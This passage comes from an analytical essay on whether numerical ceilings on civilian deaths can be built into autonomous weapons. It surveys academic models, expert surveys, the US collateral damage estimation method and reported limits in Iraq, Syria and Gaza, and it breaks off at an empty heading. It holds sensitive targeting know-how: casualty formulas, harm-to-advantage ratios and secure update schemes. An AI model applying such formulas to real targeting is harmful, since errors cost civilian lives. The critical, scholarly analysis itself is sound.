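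Setting one ceiling for many strikes also concentrates mistakes. Suppose a hundred commanders each judge one strike independently, and each has a one in ten chance of accepting too much harm. They will make about ten bad decisions, and almost never more than twenty. If one officer with the same chance of error sets a ceiling for all hundred strikes, the average is still ten. Usually there will be no bad decisions, but one time in ten the ceiling will be too high for every strike.

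A single numerical ceiling is much easier to check than a hundred hurried judgments, because lawyers can examine it before the battle and staff can lower it after the first bad strike. This helps only if someone actually reviews the ceiling and can change it. Schmitt and Thurnher's reply shows that a ceiling is not unlawful just because it is debatable, but not that an officer can choose one for a hundred strikes as freely as a commander decides about a single strike.

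### Counting military gain in lives

Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, follows the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May and proposes expressing military gain as lives saved and injuries prevented, so that it can be compared with civilian harm in the same terms. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who held that an action is right if it produces more pleasure than pain, listed seven measures for adding up pleasures and pains. Winter thinks states could adapt these measures to weigh gains against harms in war.

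Winter leaves the algorithms to states. The examples below are invented and show how the measures might apply to an attack on a tank:

| Bentham's measure | What it asks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How severe is the effect? | A death is worse than a broken arm |
| Duration | How long does it last? | A power cut may last a day, but a lost leg is permanent |
| Certainty | How likely is it? | Each person in the farmhouse has a 90% chance of dying |
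| Propinquity | How soon will it come? | The strike may save defenders at dawn, or shorten the war next year |
| Fecundity | Will more of the same follow? | A broken water main may cause disease |
| Purity | Will it avoid causing the opposite? | A military gain is less pure if the strike drives villagers to join the enemy |
| Extent | How many people does it affect? | Five people live in the farmhouse |

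In Winter's scheme, people would set the values and the weapon would only calculate with them. Officers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers could discuss the values before a war, more calmly than a soldier could under fire. States could publish them, or agree on them with other states, even with an enemy when a war breaks out. Winter would let attackers count the advantage of a whole operation, but only if they also counted its long-term harm to civilians, including harm to their mental health.

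Winter points out that governments already put figures on human life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million when deciding which safety measures were worth their cost. But the people at risk on the roads are mostly the same public that benefits from them and pays for them. In war, the attacker sets the figure and civilians on the other side usually bear the risk.

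A German commission on driverless cars was more cautious. It allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but not to weight people differently by age or sex. It declined to set general rules in advance for choosing between lives, and wanted the car to return control to the driver. Winter sees this as a gap to fill, because a weapon may have no time to return control to a person, or jamming may block its signal. The commission's position is also some evidence against the project, since it had time, expert advice and no enemy, and still did not think it could write such rules.

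Expressing military advantage in lives saved avoids a difficult comparison, but it also requires a difficult forecast. Suppose the assault on the town would kill 200 people, and destroying the tank beside the farmhouse has a 5% chance of preventing it. The strike would then save ten lives on average, more than the 4.5 deaths it would be expected to cause. If the chance is only 1%, the strike would save two lives on average, fewer than it would be expected to take. No staff could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance in the hours before a battle.

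The proportionality rule does not fit utilitarianism well, although Winter calls it a utilitarian principle. Bentham would count the suffering of everyone affected, but the rule does not count the suffering of enemy soldiers. The treaty also forbids only excessive harm, whereas Winter describes the rule as requiring gain to outweigh harm. A strike that would save four soldiers and kill five civilians fails Winter's test, and lawyers could disagree about whether it violates the treaty.

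### A formula for excessive harm

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, build the rule into the design of a complete targeting system. Their system considers a set of possible decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of attacking. For each decision it predicts the incidental harm to civilians, IH, and the military advantage, MA. The decision passes the proportionality test if:

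IH / MA ≤ p

Here p is the threshold above which harm is excessive. Under another formula, the system chooses the less harmful of two targets when their military advantage is about equal. A further formula represents the duty to minimise harm by selecting the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

The formula is short, but the system needs a great deal of information before it can use it:

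| Part of the model | What it represents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| S | The situation | Signals intelligence and the general circumstances |
| D | The decisions available | S |
| R and PR | The possible results of each decision, and their probabilities | S and D |
| Φ | A function that scores each result for each value, such as military advantage or civilian life | Sample results that people have scored by hand |
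| EV | The expected score of each decision | The scores and PR |
| G | The commander's goals, as minimum scores | The commander's analysis of the operation |
| p | The most harm allowed for each unit of advantage | The paper gives no figure |

The function Φ scores how far a possible result of an attack serves a particular value. People score example results, and a machine-learning program learns from these to score new ones. The legal tests follow explicit rules, so an investigator can see which test a decision passed or failed. Kwik and colleagues present the design as an exploration and have not built or tested it.

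The threshold p has no meaning until someone sets the scale for military advantage. Suppose p is 0.15 and a strike has a harm score of 1. If the people who scored the examples gave the destruction of a tank 10 points, the ratio is 0.1 and the strike is lawful under the test. If they gave it 5 points, the ratio is 0.2 and the same strike is unlawful. The people who chose the score therefore made the comparison between the tank and the civilians. The explicit part of the system can show that the ratio was below p, but the reason the tank scored 10 is in the learned function, which is harder to inspect.

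Using a ratio can also conflict with the duty to minimise harm. Suppose one attack has a harm score of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, while another has a harm score of 0.9 and an advantage of 10. The second has the lower ratio, 0.09 against 0.1, so the system selects it even though it would do nine times as much harm, and even if the first attack would meet all the commander's goals. If the tank is an abandoned wreck with no military value, the formula divides by zero, so the programmers need a separate rule to forbid the strike.

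*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a related model by Zurek and other researchers that divides military advantage into parts and gives each a numerical weight. The parts include ground gained, disruption of the enemy, diversion of its resources, protection of the attacker's own forces and of civilians, and damage to enemy morale. Weighting the parts separately makes more of the judgment visible, because a lawyer can ask, for example, why morale counts for half as much as ground. But choosing the parts means taking a position in a legal dispute. Winter notes that lawyers disagree about whether political effects count as military advantage, and that a claims commission accepted an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station partly because it was meant to press Eritrea into a ceasefire.

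### How far apart the experts are

Each of these schemes needs somebody to choose a number, so it matters how much the people choosing would disagree. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection* with 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) report the detailed results in Hebrew in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

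Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. According to the descriptions, there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so participants had only to judge proportionality. The researchers first asked whether the target was legitimate. Participants who said yes could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. To see whether irrelevant details changed the answers, the researchers varied the order of the attacks, whether they were set in the past or the future, and whether the question included a figure of 30 deaths.

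The academics and officers seemed to understand the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they did not agree on how many:

| Most civilian deaths allowed, among those who named a number | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
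|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even with the highest and lowest quarters of their answers excluded, the academics' figures for the headquarters differ by a factor of ten. The officers' figures differ by a factor of nearly seven. Academics from different disciplines gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience, so more expertise of either kind would probably not close the gap. But Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

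The harm allowed under a sliding scale could therefore depend more on who is on duty than on how the battle has changed. The academics' median was two and a half times as high for the headquarters as for the small air base, but two academics well within the middle of the group could differ by a larger factor about the headquarters alone. If each operator could set harm ceilings directly, the number of civilian deaths allowed for striking the same tank might be several times as high at night as in the afternoon because someone else was on duty.

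The experiment therefore supports rating a target's value separately from converting that rating into a ceiling on deaths. Experts could usually recognise the more valuable target, but they could not agree on how many deaths its value permitted. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that a "coefficient" between military value and permitted deaths was missing. Setting the conversion centrally would make an armed force's weapons consistent, but the figure could still be wrong, since experts can agree and be mistaken, as Statman and colleagues acknowledge.

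A committee would still have to decide how to combine its members' answers. The officers' median for the headquarters was 50 deaths, but their mean was 11,448 because a few people gave very large figures. Their mean for the air base was 30,888, so by that measure the less important target justified more deaths. The model with human-scored examples could have the same problem, because the most common kind of regression learns the mean of the scores it receives. A fixed scale, say from 0 to 10, would keep a few extreme scorers from dominating the mean, but it would not make the others agree.

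These figures may not apply directly to weapons. The participants read short descriptions, without the staff, intelligence reports and legal advice a real commander would have. Some of the spread may come from different guesses about how much the headquarters mattered, rather than from different views about how many deaths a given advantage can justify. Both targets were also much larger than a tank. Officers who had trained together under one policy might agree more closely, but that agreement would come from the policy.

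An earlier experiment suggests that political ideology also influences these judgments. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgments responded to the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideology. The researchers found no sign that ideology changed how much weight participants gave to the facts, which suggests that it influenced their verdicts directly. The pattern held whether participants simply weighed benefit against harm or applied a legal test with several steps. A more detailed checklist for setting military advantage values may therefore do little to reduce the influence of the setter's politics.

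Staff who revise values after a strike may also be swayed by its outcome. The law requires investigators to judge an attack only on the information available beforehand, and *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) examines how knowing the result may affect their judgment. Similarly, if a strike with a 20% chance of killing a family happens to kill nobody, staff may conclude that the harm ceiling was low enough, although the family was only lucky.

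Three of the researchers behind *Unreliable Protection* reflect philosophically on its results in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They doubt that the proportionality rule can give practical guidance when experts disagree so widely, and suggest approaching it through virtue ethics, which focuses on what a person of good character would do. This could help in choosing and training the officers who set values, but it does not give them a figure to enter. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, draws a more practical lesson, which is to concentrate on the procedure before an attack and the investigation afterwards.

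### What happens to the rule when it becomes code

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that AI will make the law of targeting more "objective", because software forces states to specify what they have so far left vague. The treaty, for example, requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a house is not in military use. A commander can apply this in good faith without a figure, but a programmer has to decide whether 80% certainty is enough to remove the doubt. The paper predicts that as software takes over more of the work, a preset level of statistical certainty will replace the standard of the reasonable commander.

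Definitions written for autonomous weapons may spread to other weapons, because an armed force will find it simpler to use the same definitions for all of them. Allies who share procedures may also settle on common figures. According to the paper, this could make the law more precise, though some states may resist to keep their freedom of action.

The word "objective" overstates what a stored ceiling achieves. A weapon with a stored ceiling produces the same result whenever it receives the same estimate, which a tired officer may not. But if an armed force stored one academic's answer from the experiment, its decisions would become more consistent without it having any better reason to choose a limit of 50 deaths rather than 500. The stored number would clarify that armed force's policy, but not what the law requires.

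Agreed figures may also change what the rule requires. At present, a range of decisions can count as "reasonable". If several allies agree that a tank justifies one expected death, an officer who wants to refuse such a strike may have to explain why, and the figure can turn from an upper limit into the normal allowance. Setting the figure conservatively would reduce this danger, as would telling officers plainly that a strike within the limit can still be wrong.

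Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, doubts that programmers can translate ideas like "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. The article concerns a different rule, which limits a state's use of force in self-defence, but that rule depends on the same ideas. Roscini contrasts it with a speed limit, which a machine can check because it is a fixed number. Roscini argues that AI systems can detect objects but don't understand concepts, and that it is unclear whether they could balance values as different as defending a state and limiting the damage.

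This is a strong objection to the model of Kwik and colleagues, in which software learns to score military advantage for situations that no person has judged. It is a weaker objection to a ceiling on civilian harm that an officer sets directly. The law provides no such number, but once the officer has set one, the weapon only has to compare its estimate of harm with it. The software no longer has to decide what a life is worth, though its estimate of harm can still be wrong.

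A fixed limit cannot account for a person's unease about a particular attack. Roscini recalls the Soviet submarine officer who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American depth charges were exploding nearby, but he refused because he was not convinced that war had begun. A weapon will not halt an attack for this reason unless someone has foreseen the kind of doubt that should stop it.

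Roscini also says that a system which reports a 90% likelihood of attack should at least show its reasons. Similarly, a harm ceiling would need a record of who set it, what they believed about the battle, and why they thought the expected military gain justified that many deaths. An officer who sets the figure directly can write this down in a few lines. When a system learns from scored examples, that judgment is spread across many people, most of whom may never have heard of the area where the weapon is searching.

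## What happened when armed forces used numerical limits on civilian deaths?

American and Israeli commanders have set numerical limits on civilian deaths for real strikes, much like the figures that officers and academics gave for a headquarters and an air base in a questionnaire. Proposals to store harm limits in weapons are still largely theoretical, so these commanders' wars offer the closest evidence of how adjustable limits might work. That evidence is about human decisions, however, because people ordered the strikes, although software helped with some of the estimates and target lists.

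### How the American method works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how all the US armed services estimate collateral damage. An analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for houses, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst goes on to the next level, where choosing the weapon more exactly shrinks the area but also restricts how the attacker may strike.

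| Level | What the analyst does | What counts as "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow the attack, then draws an area wide enough for almost any non-nuclear US weapon | No civilian objects in the area |
| 2 | Draws a smaller area for guided weapons in general | No civilian objects in the area |
| 3 | Draws an area for a particular warhead and fuze | No civilian objects in the area |
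| 4 | Allows for how well nearby buildings resist blast, and usually has the warhead explode underground or inside the target | No civilian objects in the area |
| 5 | Estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure | An estimate no higher than the limit for the operation |

The size of the area depends on how much risk the method allows. In the first three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, so it measures damage to buildings instead and allows less than 1%.

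Only Level 5 produces a number of people. Some targets go there whatever the earlier levels show, including any that civilians also use. For each building in the hazard area, the analyst calculates:

Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table for the region, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is to the explosion. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and rounds the total up to a whole number.

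Suppose a two-storey house has 2,000 square feet of floor, and half of it lies inside the hazard area. The table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. If the house is close enough for a factor of 1, the estimate is four casualties at night and one by day. With a limit of two, the analyst would rate the strike "low" but mark it for daytime only.

Casualties in this method include injured people, although officials and journalists often describe the limits as numbers of deaths. The method is cautious about small risks inside buildings because it rounds up, so an average of 0.4 casualties counts as one. It is much less cautious about people outdoors because it leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. In the valley example, it would probably not count a farm worker who might be walking through the orchard.

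### What the cut-off value decided

The limit at Level 5 was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the operation's rules of engagement. The defense secretary or the president could set it, and a regional commander could if they had not. If the casualty estimate was higher than this number, the commander had to refer the decision to the secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

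The cut-off value determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was proportionate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to ask separately whether the harm would be excessive and whether they need to refer the decision to a superior. With a cut-off of ten, a commander had the authority to approve a strike that would probably hurt two civilians, but had to refuse it if the target was an abandoned tank of no use to anyone. A strike that would probably hurt forty could go ahead if someone senior enough judged that the target justified it.

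When the estimate of civilian deaths was under the cut-off, a more junior officer still decided whether to approve the strike and could refuse. A harm ceiling in an autonomous weapon would not include that decision. Good results with cut-off values would therefore not show that ceilings are safe, because they might be partly due to officers refusing strikes they had the authority to approve.

In practice, commanders could also use the number to decide whether a strike was proportionate. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told the trade publication Defense Daily how the limits began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone crew was watching a man they had identified as the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. A military lawyer objected to a strike because four unidentified people were near Omar. Gersten believed they were bodyguards but could not prove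 it, and Omar drove away.

A few months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten says the purpose was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. A general could then say, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." NCV is the military's abbreviation for the cut-off value. The general in that example compares two numbers without saying what the target is worth. Gersten is a critic of the limits and was recalling events from long before, but his account suggests that some people wanted a number in order to end debate.

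### Limits in Iraq and Syria

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, had to approve any target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. Senator John Kerry later cited a *New York Times* report that Rumsfeld had approved more than 50 strikes under this policy, in a question to the Pentagon quoted in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009). Kerry put the threshold at 50 deaths, but Human Rights Watch and Defense Daily both give 30.

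The limit seems to have had much of its effect before any target reached Rumsfeld, so his more than 50 approvals don't necessarily mean that his review was a formality. Planners who wanted to avoid a referral had a reason to find a smaller bomb or a better time to strike. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with over 11,000 aim points, discarded many, and changed the plan of attack for many others to reduce the harm. They ended up with between 24 and 28 targets with high estimates, briefed President George W. Bush on them, and struck 20. This count doesn't match the one in Kerry's question, perhaps because it covers only targets chosen before the war.

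In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the usual limit was much lower. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the standard for coalition air strikes was zero, and that an official investigation found that a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had violated it. Gersten, a deputy commander of the campaign, told Defense Daily that the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander but would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. In effect, the US military set a separate limit by hand for each type of target.

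Permission to exceed the scale was easy to get. When Gersten expected a strike to go over the limit, he called his superior, who eventually told him to stop calling and ask Central Command instead. Gersten recalls waking its commander, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night to ask for a limit of 15. By Gersten's account, Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

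This is one officer's recollection, and the figure may not be literal. Gersten presumably asked only when he thought the case was strong, so a perfect record of approval does not prove that Austin would have approved any request. The record still shows a weakness in referral, because a call to a senior officer who always defers to the caller adds a delay but no second judgment. An autonomous weapon that referred strikes above its ceiling would have the same problem if the people answering were used to approving them.

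The US raised the limits at the end of 2016, when it relaxed its rules of engagement. The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". When Austin was defense secretary, officials discussed whether to bring the numbers back or replace them with something non-numerical.

People who study civilian harm disagreed about the loss of the limits. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm, because everyone knows what their superiors expect when the limit is one or five civilian deaths. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the limits because they forced a discussion about how much civilian harm would be acceptable before a campaign began. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for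 the Pentagon and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the limits had served little purpose, because nobody could trust the estimates of civilian deaths that commanders compared with them.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero civilian deaths ruled out lawful strikes, which prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. This harm is real, and an autonomous weapon with a limit of zero would cause it too. Whether it outweighs the lives saved depends on how much longer the war lasts, which is very hard to estimate.

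Woods's claim is plausible but hard to test. Commanders tend to relax limits when the fighting gets harder or moves into cities, and bombing a city kills more civilians whatever the limit. The relaxation at the end of 2016 came during the battle for Mosul, so a rise in deaths afterwards could be due to the new rules, the street fighting, or both.

### Limits in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that flagged men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation relied mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the officers said the army decided early in the war to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas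 operative Lavender marked. +972 called this unprecedented. Nordot reports that the figure could be as high as 100 for a Hamas commander, as in a strike that flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023.

*The New York Times* reached similar figures in December 2024 from a much larger group of sources. It interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped choose or check targets. According to Reuters' summary of the findings, *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. It also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in total. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

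According to the same investigation, in November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in an attack on a low-level target. The rules were still far more permissive than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged to *The New York Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It had earlier rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces could attack. In these replies, the military disputed what Lavender was for and whether the strikes were lawful, but did not give different figures for the limits.

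Lavender flagged people but did not attack them, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The limits still resemble the proposals for autonomous weapons in that they set a number of permitted civilian deaths for a category of target. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*, which reproduces part of the *Guardian*'s account of the same six officers, describes "pre-authorised allowances" for certain categories.

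A rise in the limit may be the sliding scale working as intended, since the scale is supposed to allow more civilian deaths when destroying a target becomes more valuable. Israeli commanders might argue that Hamas had just shown itself to be far more dangerous than they had believed. But the limit reportedly rose for rank-and-file militants as a class, and the military value of killing one of them depends on what that person does. The limit also rose immediately after attackers had killed 1,200 people and taken more than 250 hostage, when officers were under great pressure to strike back. It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether the military had changed its rating of these militants or would accept a different number of deaths for the same rating.

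According to *The New York Times*, the military could previously target such militants only when they were alone outside, but the new limit allowed it to strike them at home among relatives and neighbours. Raising the limit from close to zero to 20 removed a reason for planners to wait until the man left the house. The legal duty to take feasible precautions did not change, but a high limit makes that duty easier to forget.

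Without the daily limit, total civilian deaths could grow with the number of targets. The *Guardian* reported that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men. If the military had attacked all of them and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population of 2.3 million. Nobody has suggested that this was the plan, and most strikes would have endangered fewer people than the limit allowed. But a limit on each strike does little to restrain a force with a very long list of targets. A daily limit does restrain such a force, although in Gaza the command subject to that limit could also remove it.

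A change like this could take effect faster with autonomous weapons. Several hundred loitering munitions would apply a new limit on their next attack, whereas an Israeli officer who thought 20 deaths too many could decline to order the strike.

### Civilians missing from the estimates

A limit on civilian harm protects people only if the estimate includes them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that their method does not account for unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. It also does not apply to guns that fire directly at a target, such as a tank's cannon. They note that most incidents of civilian harm come from misidentifying the target, which estimating the blast cannot correct.

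All this assumes that the information is recent. In war, a village can empty or fill with displaced families in a single night. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 version, an analyst with only older images must warn the commander about the added risk. If troops have refined an estimate by observing who is in a building, that version treats the estimate as valid only while they keep that information current.

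Estimates also get worse when attackers hurry. Human Rights Watch found that the American procedure worked well in 2003 for most targets planners had chosen in advance. The exceptions were 50 hastily planned strikes on Iraqi leaders. A Defense Department source said Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of them because it thought it had too little time. The four strikes Human Rights Watch studied in detail killed 42 civilians.

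None of the 50 strikes killed the leader it was aimed at. US forces had located many of these leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. The bombs were precisely guided, but the target could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. Whatever limit applied, the strikes did not produce the military advantage that would have justified the civilian deaths.

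A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how wrong an estimate of civilian deaths can be. According to Defense Daily, US forces dropped a 558-pound guided bomb on a building in the west of the city to kill two snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed the snipers, but the Pentagon found that it also set off explosives Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died.

The American general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the previous two days, and Central Command had received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the attack if he had known. A stricter limit would probably not have saved these people, because even a limit of zero permits a strike when the estimate is zero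 deaths. The standard method would not have predicted the second explosion either, because it leaves out such explosions.

*The New York Times* found that the Israeli military often relied in Gaza on what the newspaper called a crude statistical model. Reuters reports that this model mainly used estimates of mobile phone usage, rather than extensive surveillance of the particular building. Such estimates may show roughly how many people remain in a neighbourhood, but they are much less informative about a single house, where thirty relatives may have gathered because it still has a cellar.

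An armed force could find such errors by comparing its predictions with the actual number of deaths. If strikes predicted to kill one person killed three on average, a limit of one would in effect be a limit of three, and the staff could correct the model or lower the limit. Estimates can also be too high, and Defense Daily quotes the argument that a better model would then give commanders more freedom to act without a false concern about casualties.

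There is little sign that US forces consistently compared predicted civilian casualties with actual ones. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the two, partly because it rarely investigated on the ground. He also recalled using old Iraqi census data to plan strikes in 2003, which made the estimates inaccurate from the start. BuzzFeed News found that the campaign against Islamic State had harmed far more civilians than the US government had admitted, so comparing predictions with official counts might not have revealed the errors.

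The Pentagon replied that civilian deaths have many causes, including the enemy's conduct, and that it was generally not practical to measure how well one estimation tool prevents them. Larry Lewis, who had written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm do differ and that the military needs statistics to correct its tools. Lewis's argument is stronger, because checking whether a tool's predictions were accurate only requires a record of each prediction and a reliable count of the dead, although it may well be impossible to say how many lives the tool has saved.

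An autonomous weapon might detect someone the American tables would have left out, such as a person walking past the target seconds before the strike. But a weapon that finds its own target has to estimate the harm on the spot, without an analyst who has studied the building. The nearest human equivalent is the quick "field" estimate that an aircrew or forward observer makes when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded version of the method with a greater risk of error.

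The weapon could record its estimate of civilian deaths before every attack, but somebody would still have to go to the building afterwards and count the dead. Otherwise, staff may never learn that a strike went badly, and will have no reason to lower the limit before the next one. Human Rights Watch found that US forces carried out all 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 without stopping to reconsider, partly because they were not effectively checking the results.

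## Can operators keep the values current?

After a bad strike, a staff can lower a harm ceiling before the next mission. It has much less time if the battle changes while a weapon is searching for targets. Somebody has to notice the change, work out how it affects the targets' value, get approval for a new value and send it, and the weapon has to receive it before it attacks.

### From the battlefield to the weapon

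In the valley example, the enemy calls off its assault at midnight, so the rating of tanks should fall from 3 to 1 and the ceiling from one expected death to 0.1. But the loitering munition overhead still has the old values. At two in the morning it will find a tank beside the roadside house, where a strike would cause 0.4 expected deaths. The staff has two hours to lower the rating and prevent the strike.

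Someone first has to notice that the enemy has called off the assault, perhaps from an intercepted order or drone footage of the column turning round. The enemy will try to hide the change, and the people who could spot it may be watching another area. Information about civilians is also hard to keep current. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that commanders need a detailed, real-time picture of the civilian environment, but lists this among the most difficult and expensive improvements an armed force could make.

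An officer then has to judge whether a column that has turned round is retreating or regrouping for another attempt. An officer worried about the town will want a second report before lowering the rating, and the weapon will use the old ceiling in the meantime. The more cautious course would be to lower the rating at once and raise it again if the column comes back.

Someone with authority must approve the new rating. If only a senior commander can do this, the update may have to wait until the commander is available. If every operator can, one frightened operator could raise the ceiling for every weapon in the air. A force could let any duty officer lower a rating immediately but require a second person to agree to an increase. Deveraux's (2026) monograph on lethal autonomous weapons identifies a gap in US Department of War policy on their employment and proposes a framework covering certification,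 authority, restrictions and accountability.

The message must then reach the right weapons, which must be able to verify that it is genuine. An enemy who could forge updates could set every ceiling to zero and make the weapons nearly useless. An enemy could also record Monday's genuine message and rebroadcast it on Thursday. Each message therefore needs a cryptographic signature to prevent forgery and a serial number so that the weapon can reject anything older than its latest update.

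The weapon should confirm that it has received the new rating, so that the staff know which ceiling the weapon is using. But a radio reply can reveal the weapon's position, so a force may prefer a weapon that only receives. An update can also arrive too late if the weapon last checks its ceiling when it begins its dive.

Suppose the staff takes 40 minutes to notice the change, 20 to judge it, 15 to get approval and 5 to send the update. The new rating arrives at 1:20, well before the weapon finds the tank. If the duty officer is away for 45 minutes, the rating arrives at 2:05, and the people in the house may already be dead.

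### How often a value is out of date

A simple invented model shows how much the interval between updates matters. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, on average once every five hours, and the staff sends a fresh value every T hours. The chance that nothing has changed t hours after an update is e^(−t/5). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the weapon's value is out of date:

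1 − (1 − e^(−T/5)) / (T/5)

The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any moment, and that no later change happens to restore the old value. It also assumes that every update is correct, arrives, and describes the battle as it is at that moment. If each update instead describes the battle as it was d hours earlier, the share becomes:

1 − e^(−d/5) × (1 − e^(−T/5)) / (T/5)

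| Invented example: time between updates | Out of date, with no delay | Out of date, with a half-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 18% |
| 6 hours | 42% | 47% |
| 24 hours | 79% | 81% |

A half-hour approval delay doubles the average time that values are out of date if a staff sends updates hourly, but hardly matters if it sends them daily. A staff that sends daily updates would therefore gain little from faster approvals unless it also sent updates more often.

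Lost updates also leave the value out of date, especially when several in a row are lost. If a staff sends hourly updates with no delay and each has a 50% chance of being lost, the value is out of date 23% of the time. If all updates arrive except during one 12-hour gap each day, slightly fewer are lost, but the value is out of date 36% of the time.

The staff could instead send an update only when something changes. If each update arrived within half an hour of the change, the value would be out of date about 10% of the time, roughly as good as hourly updates with no delay. But a weapon would also receive nothing if a jammer blocked an update, so the staff would still need to send regular messages confirming the existing values.

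Whether the values stay current depends as much on the pace of the war as on the staff's diligence. Under Zając's proposal for price tags on military hardware, commanders would set values every few days. If relevant changes came every five hours, a value set every three days would be out of date 93% of the time. In a slow war of attrition, with relevant changes every five days on average, it would be out of date 25% of the time.

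An outdated value changes the weapon's decision only if the weapon finds a target whose expected harm lies between the old ceiling and the correct one. In the valley, only the strike at the roadside house meets this condition. If the tank has become more valuable, an outdated rating makes the attacker miss a target but does not endanger civilians. However, real changes in value tend to come in bursts during heavy fighting, when weapons also find the most targets.

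### The gunship at Kunduz

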